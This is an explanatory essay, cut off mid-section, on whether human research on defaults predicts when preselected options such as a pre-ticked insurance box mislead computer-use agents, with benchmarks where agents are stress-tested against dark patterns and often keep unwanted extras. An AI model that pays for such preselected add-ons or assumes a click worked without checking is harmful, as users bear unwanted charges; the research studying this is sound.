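# Do human default effects predict which preselected options mislead computer-use agents?

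## What a default is, and what it means for an agent to be misled by one

A default is the option that takes effect unless the chooser changes it. Employers use defaults to enrol staff in pension plans, some governments use them to register organ donors, and online shops use them to sell insurance, fast delivery and subscriptions. People end up with an option more often when it is the default than when they have to select it themselves, and psychologists and economists have measured the size of this effect for decades. A *computer-use agent* is an AI model that operates software by reading the screen or page code and then clicking and typing. These agents now fill in forms with defaults like these for their users.

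An airline's payment page might show a fare of £80, fields for the passenger's name and card number, and, just above the Pay button, a ticked box beside the words "Add travel insurance, £14". A traveller who wants only the flight has to notice the box, realise that leaving it ticked will cost her £14, and untick it. If she enters her details and presses Pay without touching the box, she buys the insurance too.

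Now suppose she asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday, with no extras. The agent finds the flight, opens the same page, types the name and card number, and presses Pay. The request called for each of these steps, but it also called for a click to remove the preselected extra, which the agent left out. The traveller never saw the page, so she may learn of the mistake only from her card statement.

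### Opting in, opting out and having to choose

The ticked insurance box is a *preselection*, a default that an interface shows as an already ticked box, chosen plan or added item. It makes the arrangement *opt-out*, meaning that the traveller pays for insurance unless she unticks the box. An empty box would make the arrangement *opt-in*, but it would still set a default, because she would have no insurance unless she ticked it. To remove the default, the designer has to preselect nothing and require her to choose before she can continue, which is called *active choice*.

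British guidance for online shops, *Getting consent for additional charges when selling online* (2025), gives everyday examples of all three. A shop offers gift wrapping for £3 beside an unticked box (opt-in). A supermarket asks customers to press either "Round up" or "No, thanks" before it takes a charity donation (active choice). A ticket site adds cancellation insurance to the basket, and the buyer must tick a box to refuse it (opt-out). The ticket site's page has no ticked box, so an agent following the rule "untick everything" would still pay for the insurance.

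Pages like these are examples of *choice architecture*, the way options are arranged and presented to a chooser. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, point out that defaults are hard to avoid, because some rule has to settle what happens when a person does nothing. They also distinguish helpful defaults from self-serving ones. Preselecting the regular installation in a software installer spares most users questions they would struggle to answer, while signing them up for promotional email by default serves the supplier.

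A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers users into acts they did not intend. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on live consumer websites, includes preselection among nine types of dark pattern. It defines preselection as a preselected option that benefits the platform and that the user never explicitly agreed to. This definition excludes the installer's helpful default.

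Under the British guidance, a shop may not use a preticked box to charge for an optional extra, and a customer who leaves a default unchanged has not consented to pay. Article 22 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive entitles a buyer to reimbursement if the trader inferred consent to an additional payment from a default that the buyer had to reject. Both rules concern payments, so they don't cover a preticked box for a marketing newsletter.

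### How an agent reads the page and acts on it

An agent gets through the airline's page by repeating a cycle. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined the design of academic and commercial web agents and found that they generally observe, plan and then act. To observe, the *scaffold* (the program around the model) collects a view of the page and puts it into a prompt with the user's request. The model plans by writing the next action, such as a click on Pay. The scaffold carries out that action in a browser, the page changes, and the cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete.

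The cycle does not force the agent to check what has already happened. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who let its Claude models run a desktop, warns that Claude sometimes acts as if a step had succeeded without looking at the result. On the payment page, the agent could miss the box when it tries to clear the tick, then pay with the box still ticked.

The model's information about the insurance box depends on the view that the scaffold supplies. If the view is a screenshot, the model has to recognise a small square with a mark in it, read the label beside it, and give the coordinates of a point to click. Some recent agents receive only screenshots. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes one that gives its click coordinates on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, and the scaffold rescales them to the real screen.

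The other kind of view is text, either the page's HTML or its *accessibility tree*, an outline of the page's elements that browsers generate for screen readers and other assistive software. In the outline format of Playwright, a toolkit for automating browsers, a preticked box appears as a line with the word "checkbox" and the attribute "checked", as Playwright's *Snapshot testing* shows. An empty box gets the same line without the attribute. The opt-out and opt-in versions of the airline's page therefore differ by one word in a long page of text. Playwright's *Snapshots* still recommends text to agent developers as cheaper and more exact than images, since each element carries a reference that the model can name instead of guessing coordinates.

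Many agents receive both screenshots and a text representation of the page. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the open-source agent Browser Use received screenshots and parsed HTML, while the agents from Anthropic and OpenAI received only screenshots. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a newer product that gives Claude screenshots and the accessibility tree. Anthropic advises developers to have Claude read the tree first.

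A preticked box further down the page could be missing from both the text and the screenshot until the agent scrolls. Accessibility trees can include off-screen elements, as *OSWorld-Human* (2025) notes, but developers often trim the trees to save cost. Anthropic's browser tool returns only the visible elements of a page unless Claude requests the rest.

### The default effect and the rate of being misled

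The airline can find out how well its ticked box sells insurance by showing the box ticked to some buyers and unticked to others. The difference in sales is the *default effect*:

default effect = P(choose X when X is preselected) − P(choose X when nothing is preselected)

The traveller has a different worry, which is how often people in her position end up with insurance they did not want:

rate of being misled = P(keep X when the user does not want X)

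For example, suppose 60 of 100 buyers keep the insurance when the box is already ticked, and 15 of 100 similar buyers add it when the box is empty. The default effect is 60 − 15 = 45 percentage points. Suppose also that only 10 buyers in each group want insurance. Even if all 10 in the first group keep it, the other 50 purchases are unwanted. Those 50 come from the 90 buyers who did not want insurance, so the rate of being misled is at least 50/90, or about 56%.

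In general, if a share *k* of buyers keep the option and a share *w* want it, the rate of being misled is at least (*k* − *w*)/(1 − *w*) whenever *k* is larger than *w*. The 15 buyers who ticked the empty box appear nowhere in that formula. The default effect, for its part, takes no account of what anybody wants. So the two quantities can come apart completely, as two more invented cases show:

| Case | Keep it when ticked | Add it when unticked | Want it | Default effect | Rate of being misled |
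| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The buyers above | 60 | 15 | 10 | 45 points | at least 56% |
| Buyers who mostly want insurance | 60 | 15 | 60 | 45 points | possibly zero |
| An agent that accepts every offer | 95 | 90 | 10 | 5 points | at least 94% |

The agent in the bottom row buys the insurance whether or not the box is already ticked, so it would look almost immune in an experiment on default effects, even though it would be a terrible agent.

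An empty box is a default too, and some people who want insurance will leave it empty for the same reasons that others leave a ticked box ticked. The 15 buyers who ticked the empty box therefore undercount those who want insurance. Treating them as the full count would put the rate of being misled at 45/85 or more, about 53%. On an active-choice page, perhaps 25 would take the insurance, and measured from that baseline the default effect is 35 points instead of 45.

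Researchers measure default effects against different baselines, so the choice of baseline matters when comparing people with agents. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 sets of human data and defined the default effect as the opt-out result minus the opt-in result, leaving out forced choice. Their average for yes-or-no outcomes, about 27 points, therefore combines a default's pull towards an option with a default's pull away from it.

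*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral baseline instead. Agents shopped in a simulated grocery store with two products in each category, and in the control condition neither product was preselected. Each product was the target for half of the agents, so uninfluenced agents should pick the target 50% of the time. With that baseline the effect cannot exceed 50 points, whereas an opt-out result minus an opt-in result can in principle reach 100. The agents were told to select whichever product they preferred, so no choice could go against the user's wishes. The experiment therefore measures the default effect cleanly but not how often defaults mislead agents.

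With people, the second quantity is hard to measure even in very large datasets. Before the 2020 US election, several political campaigns preticked a box that turned a single donation into a weekly one. *Dark defaults* (Posner, Simonov and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of donations that started a weekly series rose from 2.8% to 10.1% within about a week of the change, and it attributes $43.5 million in donations to the box. These figures measure a default effect, but the records contain no direct evidence of how many donors meant to give weekly. Refunds provide partial evidence, since the box led to an extra $2.9 million in refunds of weekly donations and had no detectable effect on refunds of other donations. The refund figure leaves out donors who never noticed the repeat payments or never asked for their money back. In a small pilot experiment by the same researchers, about half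 of the people whom a similar box led into a purchase did not notice that they had made one.

Agents are easier to study in this respect, since the experimenter writes the user's request and can keep a *trace*, a record of what the agent saw, the reasons it wrote and what it did. In one of the preselection tests by Guo and colleagues, the page offers a subscription at $99.99 a year, already selected, next to "No, thanks". The agent fails unless it selects "No, thanks". Ersoy and colleagues built a shop that adds a warranty to the cart unasked, and the design succeeds if the agent checks out with the warranty still there. Across all their dark patterns, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for the pattern 41% of the time when it appeared alone.

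Guo and colleagues report an *avoidance rate*, the share of encounters in which a person or agent does not do what a dark pattern promotes. For preselection, one minus the avoidance rate is the rate of being misled, provided that the user does not want the preselected item. That assumption is fairly safe for a $99.99 subscription that the user did not request, but much less safe for a preselected delivery slot.

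### When keeping the default is the right thing to do

An agent that cleared every preselected option would annoy users and would sometimes be wrong. The user may not care about the option, as most people don't care whether a receipt arrives as a PDF or in the body of an email. She may also know less than the person who set the default. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz raise this objection to requiring people to choose, noting that when a decision is complicated, people often find choosing a bother and would much prefer a good default.

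The user may also have asked for the standard settings. In one sample task from SusBench, the agent is told to order a large pizza with one topping and "Keep all the other options as default". An agent that keeps the standard crust is doing what the user asked. If the site had also preselected a paid dessert, the instruction would literally cover that too, though few customers would mean it that way.

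An *unwanted default* is one that goes against what the user asked for or would want, and the evidence for that varies in strength. If the user says "no extras", insurance is clearly unwanted. If the user asks for "the cheapest flight", insurance is almost certainly unwanted, because it raises the total. If the user only asks to book a flight, the agent has to guess, and a grader who marks the insurance as an error is also guessing, though reasonably. Failure rates from tests with explicit instructions therefore don't measure the same thing as failure rates from tests whose instructions don't indicate a preference.

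### Four things the human evidence might predict

The most ambitious hope is that human experiments predict the size of the effect in agents. If preticking a box moves people by about 27 points, it might move agents by about as much. Testing this requires agent experiments with the same kind of baseline as the human ones, and even a perfect match would not show how often agents are misled.

Designs could rank in the same order for agents as for people even if the size of the effect differs. Agents might make far fewer mistakes than people, or far more, but still make them on the same pages, with a preticked subscription misleading both more often than a pop-up advertisement does. A developer could use the ranking alone to choose fairly well which designs to test before releasing an agent.

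Researchers have also identified conditions that strengthen or weaken default effects in humans. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in consumer decisions and smaller ones in environmental decisions. Posner and colleagues found that donors who had already started a weekly series learned to resist the box, and by the fourth week its effect on them was no longer detectable. The consumer result could plausibly hold for agents, but the learning result is less likely to, since an agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one can't learn from experience.

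The hardest thing to establish is whether defaults work on agents for the same reasons they work on people. A traveller may leave the insurance box ticked because she overlooked it, because changing it is a bother, or because she takes the tick as the airline's advice. An agent may leave it ticked because the box was outside its screenshot, or because the model read the word "checked" and treated the choice as already made. Any of these could produce the same number of unwanted policies, but they need different fixes. Supplying the full page text would help an agent whose screenshot missed the box, but not one that read the box and left it ticked.

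## How strongly defaults move people, and when they do not

In the best-known experiment on defaults, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new American state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. One group read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and another that residents were donors unless they declined. A third group had to choose with no default. Switching away from a default took a single click. 82% of people ended up as donors when donation was the default, compared with 42% when not donating was the default and 79% when there was no default.

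Compared with active choice, making people donors by default raised the donation rate by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while making them non-donors by default (opt-in) lowered it by 37. Most of these people favoured donation when asked, so a donor default had few people left to move. If the answers under active choice show what people wanted, the opt-in default kept at least 37 of every 79 willing donors (47%) off the register. That percentage measures how often the default misled people, so it is a better match for an agent buying unwanted insurance than the better-known gap between 82% and 42%.

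Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated the experiment with far more people and the analysis fixed in advance (*Defaults versus framing*, 2023). The default still had an effect, but a much smaller one.

| Share agreeing to donate | Opt-in | Active choice | Opt-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johnson and Goldstein, 161 people | 42% | 79% | 82% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, 1,446 people | 62.5% | 69.7% | 73.5% |

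The gap between opt-out and opt-in shrank from 40 percentage points in the original study to 11 in the new one, and the share of willing donors lost to the opt-in default fell from 47% to about 10%. The original study had only about 54 people per group, so its estimate was rough, but even the low end of its margin of error is above the new result. Attitudes to donation may have changed between the studies. The original result may also have become famous partly because it was unusually large.

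Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting to donation in the four opt-in countries, compared with 86% to almost 100% in the opt-out countries. In an opt-out country, someone who has never heard of the register counts as consenting, so these percentages mostly reflect how few people file a form. The difference in actual donations was far smaller. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, the researchers estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the later evidence, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the hospital services that procure organs.

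### Automatic enrolment in a pension

The other classic case involved real money. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health-care and insurance company that changed how employees joined its 401(k) plan, a retirement account they pay into from their wages. Before April 1998, employees had to sign up. From then on, the company enrolled every new employee at 3% of pay unless the employee declined.

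By the middle of 1999, 86% of the people hired under the new rule were saving, against about half of those hired in the year before it. This often-quoted comparison understates the jump, because the earlier hires had had an extra year to sign up. At the same length of service, only 37% of them had joined. The company did not assign employees at random, but the two groups were similar. It also abolished a one-year waiting period on the same day, but Madrian and Shea found that this made almost no difference to enrolment.

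The default also influenced how much people saved. Of the participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76% contributed exactly 3%, a rate that only around 10% of other participants used. Many of the 76% would otherwise have saved nothing, but Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway and picked a different rate. Most people who signed up by themselves contributed 6% or more, so the default probably led many of that 12% to save less than they would have chosen.

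The default raised participation from 13% to 80% among the lowest-paid employees but only from 68% to 95% among the highest-paid, so an average of the two increases would describe neither group well.

### The average across experiments

Pension contributions come in dollars and donor registrations in percentages, so researchers who pool experiments convert every result to a common scale. The usual one is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) within the groups. For yes-or-no choices, where the results are shares *p*, the pooled studies of defaults use this version:

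*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*(opt-out) − 2 arcsin √*p*(opt-in)

The original organ donation result works out to a *d* of about 0.86, and the replication to about 0.24. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Jachimowicz and colleagues, whose 27-point average came up earlier, pooled results from 73,675 people and found an overall *d* of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). An effect of that size would raise the share of people who end up with an option from one third under opt-in to two thirds under opt-out. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten showed no significant effect, and two were significantly negative, with fewer people ending up with the option when it was the default.

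The results also varied, and about 98% of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance differences in who took part. A new default could therefore have an effect well above or below 0.68 even if nothing went wrong.

Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for features that might explain the variation. Effects were 0.73 larger for consumer decisions and 0.47 smaller for environmental ones, although the second difference fell just short of statistical significance until the researchers added more variables. Two trained coders also judged how each default was likely to work. Effects were larger where the design suggested a recommendation or made the default look like the status quo. The effort of switching made no measurable difference, but few of the experiments had varied it.

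The researchers found no reliable difference in default effects between laboratory and field experiments, between online and offline choices, or between choices with and without real financial consequences. Even with every feature in the model, about 92% of the variation remained unexplained. The human studies give a fairly good reason to expect a stronger effect from a preticked purchase than from a preticked carbon offset, but they can't be used to predict how strong either effect will be.

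Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *The Nudge Effect of Default Option Settings*, extended the search to the end of 2020 and included Chinese-language journals. They pooled 92 studies with 112,212 participants and found a *d* of 0.59, close to the earlier figure and with just as much variation. Effects were again larger where money was involved. They were also larger in Western samples than in Eastern ones, though there were few Eastern studies. The two averages draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

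### People who already know what they want

*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the team behind the first meta-analysis, suggests a simple reason why defaults affect shopping more than environmental choices. Few people care which search engine their browser uses, so they keep the one it comes with. Many people hold firm views for or against environmental measures and will act on them. This explanation was a guess made after seeing the results, but some individual experiments fit it. In one that Zhao and colleagues describe, neither opt-in nor opt-out significantly affected the choices of internet users who cared a lot about privacy.

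White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cite a study in which a default backfired. When vaccinating sons against human papillomavirus was the default, 52% of parents agreed to it, compared with 75% when it was not. Parents may have resented the presumption, or the question may have prompted them to think harder. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is correct.

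An instruction such as "no extras" gives an agent something like a firm preference. If firm preferences make agents less susceptible to defaults, as they do people, then agents given explicit instructions should resist preselected options much better than agents asked only to book a flight.

### Two seconds to decide

White and colleagues suspected that many default effects depend on haste. In their experiments, people earned an extra 10 cents and then decided whether to give it to charity, with either giving or keeping the money as the default. Some had two seconds to decide and others had as long as they liked. Pooling all their data, including pilot studies, gave these results:

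| Time to decide | Donated when donating was the default | Donated when keeping was the default | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two seconds | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| Longer or unlimited | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

None of the four main experiments found a clear default effect among people with unlimited time. The effect became significant only when White and colleagues combined the data from all 1,564 of those people.

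In one experiment, people under time pressure had two seconds to read a question and either keep the selected answer or click the other one. They took 2.0 seconds on average, so some of them probably ran out of time and got the default without choosing it. White and colleagues point out that these participants did not report feeling short of time. Even so, the result is better evidence about pages that time out than about shoppers in an ordinary hurry. In two earlier experiments time made no difference, but the quickest participants spent about 20 seconds on one task and over four minutes on the other.

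People can keep a default even when they have a long time to decide. The employees in Madrian and Shea's study had months to change their contribution rate, and most left it at 3%.

### Suspicion, experience and stakes

A default has less effect on people who distrust whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults worked less well on people who thought the designer's aims differed from their own. White and colleagues list a study in which shoppers were offered default settings for products such as computers and holiday packages, and the sceptical shoppers moved away from the default. An airline that preselects its own insurance should arouse this suspicion, but only in buyers who notice the preselected box.

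Practice can have a similar effect, as it did on the political donors who learned to resist the preticked weekly box. Knowledge of the subject may help too. Zhao and colleagues mention a carbon-offset experiment in which the default had no significant effect on environmental economists registering for a conference. They presumably knew what an offset was worth to them, so it is hard to tell whether expertise protected them or they simply had firm preferences.

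There is only weak evidence that people check a preselected box more carefully when it costs them more. Both meta-analyses compared choices that had real financial consequences with choices that did not, and neither found a reliable difference. The comparison is crude, because it puts a 10-cent donation in the same category as a pension. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) notes a case with larger sums: opt-outs did not rise significantly when the British government raised the minimum default pension contribution from 2% to 5% and then 8% of income. However, the employer's share rose at the same time, which made leaving the scheme more expensive too.

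### What is left after several years

Defaults that people can revisit lose some of their effect later. Choi and colleagues followed employees at nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Using the method that early studies suggested, they estimated that these defaults raised saving by 2.6% of income on average. The estimate fell to 0.6% when they accounted for what happened later.

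Much of the gap between automatically enrolled employees and those who had to sign up for themselves closed because the second group gradually enrolled and then raised their contributions faster. People also changed jobs, often before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and they cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts when they left.

Fewer employees accepted the yearly contribution increases than earlier research had suggested. An influential study had put acceptance at 85%, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before their first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions went up. Across 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance stayed at 60% or above. Choi and colleagues suggest this difference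 may be because employees in their sample were more aware of each coming increase.

This correction mostly does not apply to an insurance policy added at checkout, because the purchase is over in a minute and the buyer gets no yearly reminder to reconsider it. A preselected subscription is closer to the pension, since every renewal gives the customer another chance to notice it.

### How much publication bias inflates the numbers

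Journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, so an average of published experiments can overstate the effect. The two meta-analyses of defaults checked for this with trim-and-fill, which uses gaps in the pattern of results to estimate what missing studies would have shown. Unexpectedly, both checks suggested that the missing studies had found larger effects. The adjustment raised Jachimowicz and colleagues' estimate from 0.68 to 0.80 and Zhao and colleagues' from 0.59 to 0.74. Jachimowicz and colleagues wondered whether researchers no longer bother to report successful replications of a famous effect. They also advised caution, because their tests for bias can be misleading when results vary this much.

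Researchers dispute how well *nudges* work on average, and two corrected estimates are close to zero. Nudges are changes to how choices are presented that steer people without forbidding anything or relying on financial incentives. They include defaults, reminders and calorie labels. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges and reported an average *d* of 0.43, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with several statistical models of how results get selected for publication, giving most weight to the models that predicted the data best. Their corrected average was 0.04. Szászi and colleagues used a different correction and got −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

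Neither of those averages is an estimate for defaults. Mertens and colleagues grouped defaults with other changes to how a choice is arranged, in a category called "structure". For that category, Maier and colleagues reduced the estimate from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. The data fitted "no average effect" and "some average effect" about equally well. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the data favoured an average effect by about three to one. So the correction greatly reduces the estimate for the category that contains defaults, but it does not show that defaults don't work.

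Data Colada objected that such different interventions should not be averaged, a criticism that Maier and colleagues addressed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. Maier and colleagues had found real variation within almost every category and had acknowledged that some nudges might work even if the average one does not. The objection applies equally to the original 0.43 and the corrected 0.04, and less strongly to quoting a single number for defaults.

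Government trials avoid the problem because researchers can count all of them, including those with unremarkable results. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges in academic journals with the complete records of two large American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for public agencies. The published nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the nudge units' trials. These trials also covered many kinds of nudge. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) covered many kinds as well, and after adjusting for publication bias they reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

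### Preselected answers on a screen

The experiments most relevant to the airline's insurance box are those in which people see a preselected answer on a web page and can change it with one click. Chandrashekar and colleagues ran one alongside their organ donation study. They asked 1,920 people whether they wanted to hear about future health surveys, with "Yes", "No" or neither answer already selected. An earlier experiment with 235 people had found a large default effect on this question. In the new experiment, 60.5% agreed when agreeing was the default, and 61.1% agreed when it was not.

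The wording of the question had a large effect on sign-ups. When the page said "Notify me about more health surveys", 92% of people signed up. When it said "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", so that they had to answer "No" to receive anything, only 29% did. People were randomly assigned to the two versions, so both groups should have wanted the notices about equally. Many people probably misread the double negative. Preselecting agreement raised sign-ups from 88.6% to 93.1% under the positive wording and lowered them from 33.6% to 27.6% under the negative wording. The overall effect of zero is therefore the result of two small effects in opposite directions.

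These two replications produced effects of 11 points and roughly zero. They are too few to establish a new average, but the meta-analysis's estimate of 27 points seems high for a one-click choice on a screen.

Preticking can still matter a great deal when people have little interest in the question, as with cookie notices. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Christine Utz, Martin Degeling and colleagues (2019) tested different notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website and found that preticked boxes and highlighted "accept" buttons had a large effect on what visitors agreed to. They concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to third-party tracking if nothing were preticked and each purpose had a separate choice. Most people who leave a preticked box alone have therefore probably not decided in favour of tracking.

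Websites can also get consent without preselecting anything, by making refusal harder to find. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Midas Nouwens, Ilaria Liccardi and colleagues (2020) showed 40 people various consent pop-ups as they browsed. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A careful reader will notice a preticked box and can change it with one click, but when the opt-out button is missing, even someone who reads every word of the first page has to open another page to refuse.

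Commercial pages often combine the two, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered nearly 2,000 American adults a data protection plan that would start charging them after a free period. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. A mildly manipulative version preselected "Accept and continue (recommended)" and replaced the option to decline with "Other options", and 25.8% accepted. An aggressive version made anyone trying to refuse go through more screens, and 41.9% accepted.

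The mild version changed the selected answer, added a recommendation and hid the refusal together, so we can't attribute its 14.5 extra points to preselection alone. The rise of about 7 points from the preticked box for weekly political donations is better evidence of the effect of preselection, because donors could refuse by unticking the box on the same page. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested manipulative designs separately and found that hiding information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal were especially effective at getting people to accept the plan.

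## Why people keep defaults, and what each explanation implies for an agent

A traveller might leave the insurance box ticked because she overlooks it, can't be bothered to change it or trusts the airline's advice. She may also feel that the cover is already hers, plan to deal with the box later, or prefer not to be the one who removed the cover. To separate these causes, researchers design situations that rule out one of them and check whether people still keep the default.

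The right response to a default effect depends on its cause. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2020) found that, in the models they considered, a planner cannot work out the best policy without knowing whether the effect reflects what people want or a mistake. If people keep the default for good reasons, the planner should choose the one that the fewest people will need to change. If they keep it by mistake, it may be better to make them choose for themselves. A developer whose agent keeps a default setting has a similar problem, since the agent may have overlooked the setting or may have been right to leave it.

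### The effort of looking and the effort of changing

Changing a default takes two kinds of effort: finding out whether something else would be better, and then switching to it. A person who weighs effort against benefit keeps the default when

*p* × (*g* − *s*) < *e*

Here *p* is the chance of finding a better option by examining the alternatives, *g* is how much better it would be, *s* is the effort of switching and *e* is the effort of examining. The left side is the expected gain from examining the alternatives.

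Suppose the airline's preticked box is labelled "Travel protection bundle, £14" and the traveller can't tell whether she needs it. Reading the terms would take six minutes, which costs her £2 if she values her time at £20 an hour. Unticking the box takes three seconds, or about 2p. If she sees a one-in-ten chance that the bundle is worthless to her, the expected gain from reading is 0.1 × (£14 − £0.02), or about £1.40. That is less than £2, so she does better to leave the box ticked without reading the terms. Reading them is worthwhile only if the chance is above about one in seven.

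Now suppose that an agent can read the terms for 2p of computing and untick the box for another 1p. Reading the terms is worthwhile whenever the chance that the bundle is worthless exceeds about one in 700. Even at ten times those prices, the threshold would be about one in 70. An agent that weighed its user's money against the cost of computing would read the terms of nearly every unfamiliar preselected option.

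An agent may not make this calculation, and the model pays neither the £14 nor the 2p. But developers can give an agent a reason to save effort by limiting the number of steps it may take or by rewarding quick completion during training. If effort explains an agent's mistakes, the agent should keep more unwanted defaults under a tight step limit, and more when removing an option takes five screens instead of one click. If it keeps just as many with 100 steps available as with ten, effort is probably not the cause.

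In people, the effort of switching can't be the whole explanation. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions. In one, the student had inherited money and had to choose between investments. In another version, a significant part of the inheritance was already in one of those investments, and the question stated that the taxes and fees for moving it were insignificant. Across the questions, the results fitted a simple formula:

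share choosing an option as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share choosing it in the neutral version

An option that half the students would otherwise have chosen therefore attracted about 59% of them when it was the status quo. They favoured the status quo even though switching was free in these questions. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with more than 600 Americans, found the same bias in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

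The effort of thinking is harder to rule out. Samuelson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that some of their questions gave so little information that students could reasonably have assumed there was a reason for the existing arrangement. A field experiment by Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, provides better evidence. They worked with Roshan, an Afghan phone company, to set up savings accounts for 949 employees, and randomly assigned each employee a default contribution of either 0% or 5% of salary. Participation was 40 percentage points higher among employees who started at 5%. Adding 50% to whatever employees saved raised participation by about the same amount.

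Changing the rate took no more than a text message to the human resources department. After almost all switching had stopped, the researchers tried several ways of getting people to move:

| What employees received | Employees | Changed their rate that day or the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A phone survey about their finances | 441 | 0.7% |
| A text reminder of their rate and how to change it | 224 | 2.7% |
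| An offer of a financial consultation | 469 | 11.5% |

In the consultation, an officer could calculate how much the employee would save at different rates. Employees who asked for this calculation were the most likely to switch, but some may have asked because they already planned to save more, and the officer could also change the rate during the call. Still, the reminders made switching just as easy and had much less effect. This suggests that employees found it harder to work out which rate to choose than to make the switch, whereas an agent can do the arithmetic almost instantly.

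The meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues found no effect of ease on how often people keep defaults, but few of its experiments varied the effort of switching as much as real defaults do. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) describes a game in which players chose between baskets of prizes with hidden contents and lost two points for each table cell they revealed. In some games, the computer first offered the basket with the most prizes as a default. People ended up with that basket in 51% of games without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, all now old models, ended up with it at close to the human rate without the offer and about 100% of the time with it.

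Accepting the default was a good strategy. These three models earned about 180 points a game when they had a default, compared with 175 for people and about 184 for the best possible play. Both the models and people accepted the default about as often when another basket was better as when the default was best, but nobody could see which basket was best without paying to reveal cells. The result is equally consistent with an agent that saves effort sensibly and one that takes whatever it is offered. Making the cells free to reveal would separate the two, because only the second agent would still accept every time.

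Avoiding effort can also lead people to reject a default. Someone who doesn't want to read the terms can untick the box without reading them, and may lose cover she needed. Similarly, in the basket game, Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the initial offer when it had no examples of human play, though it often picked the same basket later.

### Taking the default as advice

People may keep a default because they think whoever set it knew what was best. For example, an employer that enrols everyone in a pension appears to be advising its staff to save. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) tested this idea in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. It concluded that a policymaker's choice of default can reveal the policymaker's attitude, and that this partly explains default effects.

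The meta-analysis is consistent with this. Its coders rated how strongly each design implied a recommendation, on a scale from 0 to 2, and each extra point was associated with an effect 0.32 larger, nearly half the average effect. The ratings are a rough measure, because the coders judged from descriptions and didn't know what participants had thought.

Defaults also work when they cannot be recommendations. In the Afghan experiment, employees knew that a lottery had set their starting rate. Three quarters of those surveyed later said they believed the company's matching contributions were assigned at random, and only 14% said they did not. Of 472 employees, 6 actively chose to save 5%, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. If employees had taken 5% as expert advice, more of them should have chosen it. The 40-point effect therefore did not depend on a recommendation, although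 one might have made it larger.

A preselected box could work as advice for an agent too. Models learn from a lot of text in which "recommended" settings are sensible, and developers train them to follow instructions. An agent might therefore treat the airline's preselected box as guidance from someone with authority, even though the airline earns money from the insurance. If so, the agent should leave the box ticked most often when the page attributes the choice to a consumer organisation, less often when it attributes the choice to the airline, and rarely when it attributes the choice to a lottery.

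Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, ran a similar test by changing the wording around a prefilled number. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, decided how much to take from a shared resource in one game and how much to contribute to a public good in another. The researchers measured how much prefilling an answer raised the probability that a model would give it.

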